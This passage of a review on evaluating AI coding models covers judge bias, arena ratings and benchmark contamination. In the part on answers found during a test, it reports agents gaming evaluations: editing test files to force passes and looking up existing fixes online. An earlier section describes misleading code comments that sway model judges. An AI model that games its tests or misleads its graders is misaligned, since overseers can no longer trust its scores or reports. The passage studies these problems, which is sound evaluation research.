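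The results are nonetheless good evidence that current models can judge short functions well. But before the final correction of labels, GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9% of correct programs when giving a verdict alone, and GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8%, so the two could give very different scores to the same set of patches. Patches to large projects are also much harder to judge, because the judge has to know code outside the patch and descriptions often leave the required behaviour unclear.

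### Comments, labels and answer order

A good judge should give the same verdict when only the presentation changes. Moon, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), using six models and 2,000 human solutions to beginners' contest problems in five programming languages. They added comments, renamed variables or inserted unused functions, none of which affected what the code did.

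Adding the comment "correct code" raised the share of correct C++ programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted from 65.2% to 81.8%, but it also raised the share of incorrect ones it accepted from 20.7% to 36.5%. The comment made the model more lenient without making it more accurate. A comment that misdescribed the task had the opposite effect, lowering GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%. Asking the judges to write test cases before giving a verdict did not remove these effects. The models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead, but a benchmark can easily strip comments before grading or check whether they change the verdict.

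Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied judges that choose the better of two answers. They used 5,352 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong, showed each pair in both orders, and attached a short note about each answer to the judge's instructions. The notes favoured, or were meant to favour, the answer shown first. For one judge, Qwen3-4B, the accuracy on code-writing tasks changed as follows:

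| Note about the first answer | Accuracy when the first answer is right | Accuracy when the second answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% |
| A refined revision of the other answer | 76.7% | 65.5% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Comes from a well-known model | 70.0% | 75.7% |
| Comes from the judge's own model family | 67.4% | 73.9% |
| Longer and more detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% |

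Even without a note, this judge favoured whichever answer came second, while another small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, favoured whichever came first. Describing an answer as "refined" moved about one verdict in ten towards it, whether or not that answer was right. The note about length had the opposite of its intended effect, making the judge less likely to choose the answer it described.

Labelling code as the work of a related model hardly changed Qwen3-4B's judgments. This is only weak evidence against favouritism, because a judge might ignore the label and still prefer code written in its own style. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) lists a preference for one's own answers among the known weaknesses of model judges. Farrag reports that the judges in that study underestimated the correctness of human-written code. In SWE Atlas, a Claude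 model graded other Claude models, yet GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score when each model ran in its maker's harness. This result is evidence against a large bias, but a small one could still affect close rankings.

Both Qwen models are far smaller than the judges that leading benchmarks use, but Zhao and colleagues also tested a commercial GPT model. A note about rich formatting and trivia reduced that model's accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%. Evaluators can deal with order effects by running each comparison in both orders. A panel of judges, like the one Snorkel AI adopted, reduces random variation, but it helps less with a bias that all its members share.

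### Preference votes

Arenas replace the written rubric with votes from users. In Copilot Arena, a programmer sees two completions from different models in their editor and inserts one into the file. In Chatbot Arena, a user types a request and chooses between two replies. BigCodeArena also runs the code so that voters can try the result, and web-development arenas show two working pages side by side.

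Arenas usually turn votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each model a rating R and assumes that the probability of a voter preferring model A to model B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The software then finds the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to winning 64% of the votes between the two. The scale has no fixed zero, so a rating measures how a model compares with the others, not whether its code works.

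A single rating also hides disagreement between voters. Suppose voters who run the code prefer model A 80% of the time, while voters who only look at it prefer A 30% of the time. If half of the voters run the code, A wins 55% of the votes and leads by about 35 rating points. If only a quarter do, A wins 42.5% and trails by about 53 rating points, even though the models' code is the same.

Voters can often judge whether an answer suits their needs, which no hidden test can do. A person who inserts a completion knows the rest of the file and has a reason to choose well. But voters rarely see how code handles unusual input, whether it is secure, or how easily someone could change it a year later. When they are shown a working web page, they see almost none of its code. Replies may also be too long to compare properly. In a sample from *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal,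 Shar and colleagues, 2026), the two completions in a typical Copilot Arena pair differed by 5 lines, while the code in a typical pair of chat replies differed by 123.

Mittal and colleagues asked 13 model judges to predict developers' preference votes, using around 500 pairs each of completions, chat replies and edits to existing code. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on completions. It made the same choice for about 82% of pairs when the order of the two options was swapped, and matched the developer's choice on 68.1% of those pairs. On edits, the highest agreement rate for any judge was 56.1%, barely better than guessing.

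People had trouble predicting the votes too. Mittal and colleagues showed other annotators 30 examples of each task type. The annotators' majority choice matched the original user's for 83.3% of completions, 70.0% of chat examples and 66.7% of edits. With so few examples, each figure has a margin of error of well over ten percentage points. But the results suggest that much of the judges' failure on edits comes from differences between developers, or from reasons that only the original user knew.

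Some of the differences were systematic. In chat, judges preferred longer explanations of the code, while people preferred shorter ones. In completions, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code matched the required function, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. For example, one developer was writing a function that counts, for each day, how many days in a row up to then a stock's price had been no higher than it was that day. One completion set the first day's value before the loop, and the other handled every day inside it. The developer chose the completion that set the first day separately, but five of the eight judges that gave the same answer whichever completion they saw first chose the other.

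### Reliable grading of the right things

The usual objection to rubrics is that they are subjective. This can mean that graders answer the same question differently, which is a reliability problem, or that the rubric contains the wrong questions, which is a validity problem.

Reliability depends largely on careful design. SWE Atlas reached high agreement between judges by splitting quality into small factual questions, far higher than one would expect from people asked for an overall verdict. Using subjective criteria therefore does not in itself make a benchmark arbitrary. Leaving them out is also a choice, because a benchmark that uses only tests in effect gives all its weight to behaviour and none to readability or design. That weighting may suit a script that someone will run once, but it is a poor match for a library that others must maintain for years.

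High agreement between judges does not prove that their scores are valid, however. Judges that counted the lines in a patch would agree perfectly. Model judges can also share a preference that developers do not have, as with the long explanations in chat. The people who checked the SWE Atlas judges applied the same rubric, so their agreement shows that the judges read the items correctly, but not that a maintainer would care about those items. The experts' review of the items is better evidence on that point, and so is FrontierCode's use of maintainers, although one maintainer per task is a very small sample.

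Researchers could test a rubric directly by having several of a project's maintainers rank the same patches without seeing it, then comparing their rankings with the rubric's. The most one could reasonably expect is for the rubric to agree with the maintainers about as well as they agree with each other. Researchers could also check whether merged patches with high scores needed fewer corrections later. Cognition's June announcement reports neither test.

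Publishing each model's results on each criterion would also help, and would not require publishing the tasks. Readers could then apply their own weights. A model that leads under every sensible weighting is a safe choice, but a lead as small as Opus 5.5's 2.7 points over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 could easily disappear under different weights.

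## Signs that models have seen the answers

Hidden tests, maintainer reviews and rubrics are all used to assess the finished patch, which can look the same whether a model worked it out, memorized it in training or found it during the test. Researchers therefore look for other evidence by prompting models for answers they should not be able to give, comparing generated code with reference code, and reading the logs of test runs.

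### How answers reach a model

A model could have seen the answer to a SWE-bench task in many places besides the original issue and pull request. Later versions of the software contain the fix, and release notes may describe it. The benchmark's own files pair each issue with its gold patch, and anyone can download them. People also write about the tasks, and OpenAI's post warning of contamination prints three gold patches.

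Developers would struggle to remove every benchmark answer from training data. Even if they filtered out every copy of the benchmark, a model could still learn the fix for an old Django bug from a current copy of Django. A model can therefore have "seen the answer" by training on the benchmark itself or only on a popular library.

The most direct way to find out whether a model has seen a benchmark's answers is to search its training data. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) does this for HumanEval and MBPP, using public collections of training text. Leading companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to infer exposure from a model's output.

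### OpenAI's contamination probe

OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. One of the 31 seemingly near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved comes from Django. Its hidden tests use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2, and noted that the code it was working on might be older. It then decided to add the parameter.

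Memory very probably changed the result here, because a programmer who had only the description and the old code would have had little reason to choose that name. GPT-5.2 only needed to remember one name from Django's public release notes, so it could have done this without remembering the gold patch or ever having seen the benchmark. It would not have this help with a feature that nobody has written yet.

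To find out how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and the chat version of GPT-5.2 about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. In up to 15 turns per task, it could change its instructions and questions, or write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strong cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

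All three models reproduced a gold patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. In the most convincing published example, Gemini was given the ID of the task about line breaks in usernames and produced the subject of the issue, the corrected search pattern and the line numbers of the change. Nobody could work out those details from an ID. However, the ID contains the pull request number, so Gemini may have learned the fix from GitHub rather than from the benchmark's files.

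The other two examples are weaker evidence than they seem. GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of an issue's title, which said that a Django login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and function, and wrote a two-line check that returns early `if username is None or password is None`. The two lines match the gold patch but their position doesn't, although OpenAI describes the answer as the exact gold patch. GPT-5.2 put them at the top of the function, while the gold patch puts them after the code that looks for the username under another name, such as an email field. As written, GPT-5.2's version would reject logins that supply the username that way.

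The person who reported the issue also suggested those two lines, so every model that takes the test receives them in the task description. GPT-5.2's answer is good evidence that it had seen the issue or the fix in training, but what it had memorized gave it no advantage on that task.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and four lines of code from astropy, an astronomy library. The fix was to delete them. They were in the old code, which any agent can read during the test, and GPT-5 had already mentioned in its question what the fix was meant to stop.

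OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model recalled, so the probe can't be used to estimate any model's contamination rate or to rank the models. The post also doesn't describe a control, such as asking the same questions about tasks written after the models were trained. With 500 tasks, three models and up to 15 turns each, the judge may have rated as many as 22,500 replies, so even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. OpenAI also says models are more likely to solve problems they saw in training, but gives no figures for this.

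The same procedure found rarer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete gold patch word for word. This is some evidence that models had less exposure to Pro's answers, but its patches are also much longer, which makes them harder to reproduce exactly.

### Guessing file names and missing code

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025), an earlier study, made the kind of comparison that OpenAI's post lacks. It tested models from 2024 and 2025 on Verified and on similar tasks from elsewhere. In the first test, a model received only the project's name and the issue, and had to name a file that the gold patch changes. In the second, it received the issue and the file without the functions that the gold patch changes, and had to write the missing functions. The researchers measured what share of the five-token sequences in the model's output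 also appeared in the fixed code.

These are the results of the best model on each test:

| Source of the tasks | Correct file named (o3) | Correct file named, issues without file paths (o3) | Overlap with the fixed code (Claude Opus 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% | 34.9% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% | 28.7% |
| Newer issues, same projects | 59% | 50% | 18.2% |
| Seven other popular projects | 55% | 47% | 13.9% |

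Liang and colleagues conclude that models remember individual benchmark tasks and are also biased towards the benchmark's 12 projects. The file test is weak evidence that models remember individual tasks, because someone who knows Django well could guess where its login code is without having seen a particular issue. OpenAI had also selected clear issues for Verified, which could explain the seven-point gap between Verified and the rest of SWE-bench. The 17-point drop on newer issues from the same projects is harder to explain that way, although those issues may be more difficult or may involve files that the projects have since moved.

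A further weakness of the comparison with other projects, which include PyTorch, pandas and SciPy, is that the paper does not report how many files a model had to choose among in each. The difference is also slightly smaller than the abstract suggests. The abstract gives the best score on outside projects as 53%, but the paper's chart shows 56%, for Claude Opus 4.

In the second test, a model could score well by remembering the project's code rather than the fix, because most of a function usually stays the same when someone repairs it. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each answer with both the buggy and the fixed version. On Verified, the Claude models' answers were a few percentage points closer to the fixed version, and the OpenAI models' answers were generally less than two points closer. On the newer issues, most models' answers were closer to the buggy version. This suggests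 that the models had mostly learned the projects' code and, to a lesser extent, the fixes.

In a third test, Liang and colleagues gave models the lines just before each change and asked them to continue. Models reproduced at least one changed block exactly on between 11.7% (o3-mini) and 31.6% (Claude Opus 4) of Verified tasks. The test was run only on Verified, so there is no comparison to help distinguish memory from good guessing. This is a serious problem because many fixes are only a line or two long.

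### Giving the same answer every time

A model that remembers a patch should produce the same one each time, while a model that works out its answer should produce varying patches. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) tested this by giving Claude Opus 4.6 nine Verified tasks, five times each, in separate sessions at temperature 0.

On the username and login tasks that OpenAI had used as examples, all five patches matched each other character for character and were close or identical to the gold patch. The model answered within six seconds on average and wrote no analysis first. On OpenAI's third example, the astropy task, the five patches varied and differed from the gold patch, so Song classed it as a false alarm. The test used a different version of Claude, so this result does not show that Opus 4.5 had no memory of the astropy task.

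The identical answers that Song treats as a sign of memory have a simpler explanation in both Django tasks. The issues propose all or nearly all of the fix, so a model that merely follows the suggestion will also give the same answer each time. Short answers also have fewer chances to diverge. The answers to Song's two tasks were all under 260 tokens long, and in the pair of Django runs that Bjarnason and colleagues traced, the first difference came only after 93 tokens.

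Song reports perfect separation between contaminated and genuine answers, with a p-value of about 0.012. But he grouped the tasks after seeing the model's behaviour, including how much its answers varied, and the scores he compared depend partly on that variation. The groups overlap under the labels he had assigned beforehand. The method may still be useful for long patches that a model could write in many ways, but nine tasks are too few to establish that.

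### Copying whole programs from memory

The clearest evidence of large-scale recall comes from *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models build whole programs. For each of 186 tasks, 13 models received a written specification and an empty folder. Every task is based on a public GitHub project but has a new specification and new hidden tests. The models had no network access, so any copied code had to come from memory.

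To measure copying, Ding and colleagues split the generated code and the original project into overlapping windows of 12 tokens and calculated

containment = matching windows / all windows in the generated code

Two programmers often write the same five tokens in a row, but they are unlikely to produce long runs of matching 12-token windows unless one has seen the other's code. A containment above 50% across a whole program is therefore strong evidence of memorization.

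| Model | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% | Extra success on tasks above 50%, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 | +9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 | +5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.9% | 2 | 1 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |

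Fable 5 reproduced at least half of its code from the original project on about one task in six, while the other seven models did not reproduce more than half on any task. Fable 5 solved those tasks no more often than its other tasks. One forgotten or altered piece of code can be enough to fail a hidden test.

Each of these differences has a margin of error of around 20 points, because each model has only 24 to 30 high-overlap tasks. If memory accounted for all of Opus 5's 9.6-point difference on 25 of the 186 tasks, it would have added only 1.3 points to the model's overall score of 67.7%. At the upper end of the margin, it would have added about four points.

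Both calculations assume that, without memory, the model would have solved the high-overlap tasks as often as the others. If those tasks were harder than average, memory may have helped more than the calculations suggest. Memory might also have helped on tasks below the 50% line. Still, the results are good evidence that the model could have solved some of the tasks without copying the solutions.

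### Exposure and advantage

When a model recalls details it could not have worked out, that proves it has seen them before, but not that seeing them raised its score. Fable 5 did no better where it copied most, whereas remembering a single name, `edit_only`, probably turned a failure into a pass for GPT-5.2. How much a model remembers is therefore a poor guide to how much the memory helps. For this reason, *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), which reveals each issue to a model piece by piece, distinguishes between recalling a file's name, the logic behind a fix and the exact lines of the fix.

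A model may have seen the answers even if it recalls nothing when questioned. For example, a search for gold patches would have missed GPT-5.2's knowledge of `edit_only`. The questioner may also choose the wrong prompts, which is why OpenAI allowed 15 turns. Developers can also train a model not to repeat long passages, which would hide the exposure but might not remove what the model learned from it.

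Low overlap with the gold patch has the same limitation, since a model can remember a design and implement it with different code. Raghavendra and colleagues compared passing patches in SWE Atlas with the gold patches and found no sign of word-for-word copying on the refactoring and test-writing tasks. They take this as evidence that models can't solve the tasks by repeating the gold patch, but not as proof that the benchmark is free of contamination.

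### What laboratories disclose

Companies can check their models for contamination more thoroughly than outsiders can, because they know what the models trained on, but their public statements have been brief. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists the model at 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, behind Claude Opus 4.7 at 64.3%. In a footnote to these scores, OpenAI warns that laboratories have noticed evidence of memorisation on the benchmark. Two months earlier, the company had recommended Pro partly because it seemed less contaminated than SWE-Bench Verified. The main text of the announcement presents the 58.6% as a sign of progress without repeating the warning.

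Anthropic writes in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its memorisation screens flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. The model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 held when Anthropic excluded those problems. Anthropic does not say how the screens work, how many problems they flagged or what either model scored on the rest.

This is useful evidence that Opus 4.7 improved on its predecessor, if the screens caught most of the problems that mattered. It does not cover comparisons with other companies' models, whose exposure may differ, or show that the published scores are free of the effect. Raghavendra and colleagues say Anthropic excluded the flagged problems from its headline scores, but Anthropic mentions the exclusion in its footnote only as a check on the model's lead.

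A fuller disclosure would give the number of flagged tasks and each model's score with and without them. Ideally, a comparison would exclude the same tasks for every model. If each company excluded only the tasks its own model had memorized, the models would be scored on different tasks.

### Answers found during a test

An agent with access to the internet or a project's later history may find the existing fix while it works. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards institute NIST, calls this solution contamination. Unlike exposure in training, it can happen even with tasks published after the model's release. A score obtained this way overstates what the agent could do for a user, who would normally be asking for a fix that does not exist yet.

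Looking up an answer during a test usually leaves a record, unlike recalling it from training. In late 2025, CAISI described using a language model to search the logs of its earlier evaluations for suspicious actions. People then checked each case in which cheating appeared to have succeeded. They confirmed that o3 had used newer versions of the code to solve two of 498 Verified tasks, which would raise its score by at most 0.4 points. They found no successful lookups by the four other models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did view some later changes to projects, but not the fix for the issue it was working on. CAISI cautions that its tool may have missed cases.

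Agents tried to pass in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. Some edited the test files, for example, which had no effect because the grading software restores those files before running them. Counting every suspicious action as a false pass would therefore overstate how much a score is inflated.

Later figures for SWE-Bench Pro are much higher. According to Clawdbytes (2026), a website that summarised Datacurve's audit, lookups accounted for about 18% of Claude Opus 4.7's passes in the sample and 25% of Claude Opus 4.6's. The sample allowed at most 90 attempts per model, so each percentage probably rests on a dozen or so attempts. The figures are good evidence that lookups happened but give only a rough estimate of how often.

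For a model that passes 64% of tasks, 18% of its passes would be worth nearly 12 points, but blocking the lookups might lower its score by less, because it might solve some of those tasks without help. The model that Dan and colleagues found copying from GitHub lost about a third of its copied passes when they blocked the site. Those 114 tasks were worth 15.6 points on the original benchmark.

Researchers can measure this loss by running the same agent with and without access, whereas transcripts show only that a lookup occurred. Dan and colleagues found that, with the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25. For their main evaluation, they blocked all network access except the connection to the model and removed the fixes from the projects' histories. Opus 5 still scored nearly perfectly, so it did not need lookups.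 However, the fixes had been public before its training, and blocking the network can't remove anything the model remembers.

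## Experiments on how much exposure raises a score

Finding a benchmark's answers in a model's training data does not show how much they raised its score. To measure that, researchers would need two copies of the model with identical training, except that only one had seen the answers. Both copies would then attempt the same tasks:

effect of exposure = score of the exposed copy − score of the unexposed copy

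The second copy rarely exists for a commercial model, because the laboratory would have to pay for training twice. Some studies compare tasks instead. *BenchChecker* (2026) recalculated the scores of the top ten entries on two leaderboards after excluding tasks it had flagged as contaminated. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their value on SWE-bench Verified and by up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark. On Verified, every entry's score fell by more than 20% on tasks rated at one to four hours of work, but by less than 10% on quicker tasks.

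These drops in score do not isolate the effect of exposure, because the flagged tasks may also have been easier. A well-known bug with a clear description is probably both more common in training text and easier to fix. Excluding such bugs would lower a model's score even if it had not memorized any of them.

Researchers can avoid this problem by training small models themselves, so that they control what data each copy is trained on. They can also use an existing model and change the tasks so that memorized details no longer fit.

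### Putting a test into the training data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) came closest to the ideal comparison in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, though with mathematics rather than code. They trained dozens of models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. With up to ten copies, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to the ceiling.

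The models had memorized the solutions but learned very little mathematics. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. Long solutions were harder to reproduce than short ones. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40.

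The effect can also fade as training continues. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted benchmark answers early in a training run and found that the model could forget them, although answers inserted 144 times still had a measurable effect much later. So a benchmark that entered the training data once, years before a model's release, may have added nothing to the model's score.

Exposure late in training can raise scores far more. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, meaning it trained an already finished model further. The model averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks after fine-tuning on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks. But it averaged 61.2% with 1.2 million clean examples, so someone who saw only the 53.3% could not tell whether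 it came from leaked answers or from more ordinary training.

Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model had 344 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and larger models gained more from the same number of copies. Their threshold of 100 copies therefore can't be used to estimate how many a frontier model needs.

### Content matches in Olmo 3's training data

Training data can also contain the same problem in different words, which is called soft contamination. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 to find out how common this is. They covered 1% of the text from the main stage of training and all the data from the later stages, about 260 gigabytes in total.

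The search began with a program that converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content, and picked out the texts whose embeddings were closest to that of each benchmark problem. Gemini 3 Flash then judged whether each of these texts set the same task, set a larger task that included it, or supplied the main idea needed to solve it. Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted.

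One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a list of lists into a single list. The benchmark's solution keeps a stack of items still to process. The search found a function in Olmo's data that does the same thing by calling itself on each inner list. The two functions share almost no text, but a model that has learned either one can solve the problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such match for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. Easier contest problems were more likely to have one.

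The 100% figure may be too high, because a single false alarm is enough to give a problem a match. On MBPP, the first judge accepted about 5% of pairs that researchers had labelled unrelated. If it made that error independently on 100 unrelated texts for each problem, 99% of problems would appear to have a match (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). But the second judge should have removed many of these errors, and about 90% of MBPP problems had a match in the single closest text. The CodeForces figure is less likely to be inflated, since the first judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs there. It is probably too low, because the judge missed 30% of the cases where a larger problem contained the test problem, and the search skipped 99% of the main training text.

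A large collection of code very likely contains a function that flattens a list. For a benchmark of beginners' exercises, 100% mostly shows that the exercises are common. The CodeForces result is more surprising, because contest problems are supposed to require a new idea.

### Why standard filters miss them

Laboratories usually remove benchmark material by searching for shared strings of text. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published methods on the matches they had confirmed:

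| Method | CodeForces matches removed | MBPP matches removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (50 characters in common) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's (13-token sequences in common) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These filters are built to catch copies, but two solutions with different variable names and loops share few long strings. A stricter threshold would not help much, because it would also remove unrelated code that happens to share a common phrase.

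Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported scores. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, the model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. It had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, in the previous stage, where Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies. The Olmo team has since corrected the error. It would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because nobody could have found the error in a model with secret training data.

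### Training on half a benchmark

Spiesberger and colleagues studied how content matches affect a score by dividing MBPP into two halves. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material based on one half and tested it on the original problems from both. A model that only memorizes particular answers should improve only on the half it trained on, while one that learns something more general should improve on both. They also used HumanEval to check whether any improvement extended beyond MBPP.

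| Material used for fine-tuning | Half used in training | Other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| New versions with the same content | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar texts that were not matches | Not applicable | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Training on exact copies raised the score by 16.6 points on the problems the model had trained on and by 2.4 points on the rest, the pattern expected from memorization. Training on new versions of half the problems raised the score by 8.7 points on that half and almost as much, 7.2 points, on the other half.

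The evidence for a gain on MBPP's other half is thin. With about 210 problems in each half, the scores have standard errors of roughly 3.4 points, so the difference between two scores has a margin of error of about 9.5 points if they are independent. The 16.6-point gain is clearly larger than that, but the 7.2-point gain is not. Comparing results problem by problem would be more precise. Support from other benchmarks is mixed. New versions raised scores by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark of murder mysteries, but barely helped on ZebraLogic, where one kind lowered scores by more than 8 points.

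Spiesberger and colleagues use "shallow generalization" to mean a gain that reaches the other half of a benchmark but not related benchmarks. Their coding experiment doesn't fit this description, since HumanEval rose by 11.7 points, more than MBPP did. One possible reason is that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the new solutions, with an explanatory comment above each line, so Olmo may have learned to write better short functions from a stronger model's worked examples. The experiment measured only additional exposure, because Olmo's original training data already contained a match for every MBPP problem.

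### The "natural rate" experiment

In the study, soft contamination at a realistic rate raised scores by 10 to 11 points on MuSR's murder mysteries, which are not a coding benchmark.

The exposure rate comes from MBPP, a coding benchmark. Of the 0.1% of training texts closest to an MBPP problem, about 40% were matches, which suggests that 4 in every 10,000 training texts match any given problem. Spiesberger and colleagues tested this rate on MuSR because Olmo's later training data contained no matches for it. They fine-tuned two copies of each model, a comparison that is missing for commercial models. They trained the first on 10,000 ordinary examples. For the second, they replaced 500 of those examples with new versions of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery.

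After ten passes through the data, the contaminated copy of Olmo 3 scored 62.4% on 125 other mysteries, and the clean copy scored 51.0%. For Qwen3-8B the scores were 68.9% and 59.0%, and for Qwen3.5-9B they were 74.7% and 63.3%. Olmo's result is the weakest evidence of the three because its two copies scored about the same after five passes, and much of the later gap came from the clean copy getting worse.

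Ordinary training data also probably doesn't contain matches at the rate used in the experiment, 4 in 10,000 texts for each problem. Because all 125 mysteries had new versions, murder mysteries made up 5% of the contaminated training set. At the same rate, texts matching the 257 problems in MBPP's test set would make up about 10% of Olmo's training data, unless many texts matched several problems. Many probably do, since a program counts as a match for every exercise it contains. In that case, a better imitation of MBPP would use a small number of texts that each cover several problems, rather than a block of near-identical puzzles. The gain shows that practice on close variants helps on a narrow type of puzzle, but it should not be subtracted from any model's coding score.

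### Facts that a model cannot work out

On ordinary problems, a correct answer can come from memory or from a learned method, and the two are hard to separate. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) removed the possibility of a learned method by building tasks around private facts.

One type of task requires a Python function that keeps the records whose value is at least 3, 5, 7 or 9. A private register assigns one of these thresholds to the task's unique key, and nothing in the task reveals which. The model picks a number, a fixed program inserts it into the function, and the function runs on 16 hidden datasets. Only the registered number gives the right output on all of them. A model that has not seen the register can only guess, so it should be right 25% of the time.

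Singh made 1,024 such tasks in Python and 1,024 in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. He trained two versions of each model for each language. Version A's training data included the register's entries for half of the tasks, and version B's included the entries for the other half, so only one version was trained on each task's fact. The two versions otherwise received the same kinds and amounts of training.

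For a task f, let S(f) be the share of correct answers from the version that saw its fact, and U(f) the share from the version that did not. With F tasks, the effect of exposure is

τ = (1/F) × Σ [S(f) − U(f)]

It is how much better the version with the fact did than the version without it, averaged over all tasks. Each task is compared only with itself, so the result cannot come from the exposed tasks being easier.

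| Model and language | Fact not seen | Fact seen | Gain in points | Gain after rewording | Gain after changing field names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

The 95% intervals for these gains all exclude zero, but the gains are small given that each fact appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. If a model answers correctly whenever it remembers the fact and otherwise guesses, the share of facts it remembers is the gain divided by 0.75, which here is between 4% and 14%.

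Schaeffer and colleagues found that rewording wiped out the benefit of exposure, while gains survived rewording in Singh's experiment, which tested a different kind of memory. Schaeffer's models had to reproduce a whole solution from a problem whose text had changed. Singh's reworded tasks kept the same key and registered answer, so the model still had the one cue it needed. Similarly, rewording a SWE-bench issue would do little to prevent recall of a short fact, such as the `edit_only` parameter that GPT-5.2 remembered, but might disrupt recall of a long patch.

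### Why LeakScale gives no correction for SWE-bench

The LeakScale experiment does not justify subtracting 3 to 11 points from a SWE-bench score to correct for exposure. In LeakScale, a model can beat chance only by using memory. On SWE-bench, a model can often write the fix without having seen it, and in those cases remembering the fix does not raise its score.

Suppose a model can solve a share p of tasks unaided and remembers enough to pass a share r of all tasks, and that the two are unrelated. Memory then raises its score by

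r × (1 − p)

With r at 14%, a model that solves 30% of tasks unaided would gain 9.8 points, and one that solves 80% would gain only 2.8. The gain would be larger if models mainly remembered the fixes they could not write, and smaller if they mainly remembered easy ones. LeakScale does not show which is more common.

The size of r does not carry over either. Choosing one of four values requires memorizing much less than writing a patch does. Singh trained the models on each fact 64 times in a short final stage, whereas a fix in an open-source project may appear many times or only once, at any stage. Singh also scaled the added training by a factor of 0.28 to 0.44, and sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7 or, for Gemma on SQL, 1.8. Other settings would probably have produced different gains. Frontier models are much larger, and some can reproduce long stretches of code from memory, so the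 true effect for them could be larger as well as smaller.

LeakScale does establish that exposure alone can raise a score on executable coding tasks.

### The same repository under different names

Experiments on SWE-bench need a different design, since nobody can remove a frontier model's knowledge of repositories such as Django. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* instead tests the same models on altered repositories. The bug and the required behaviour stay the same, but details a model remembers from the original code should no longer match.

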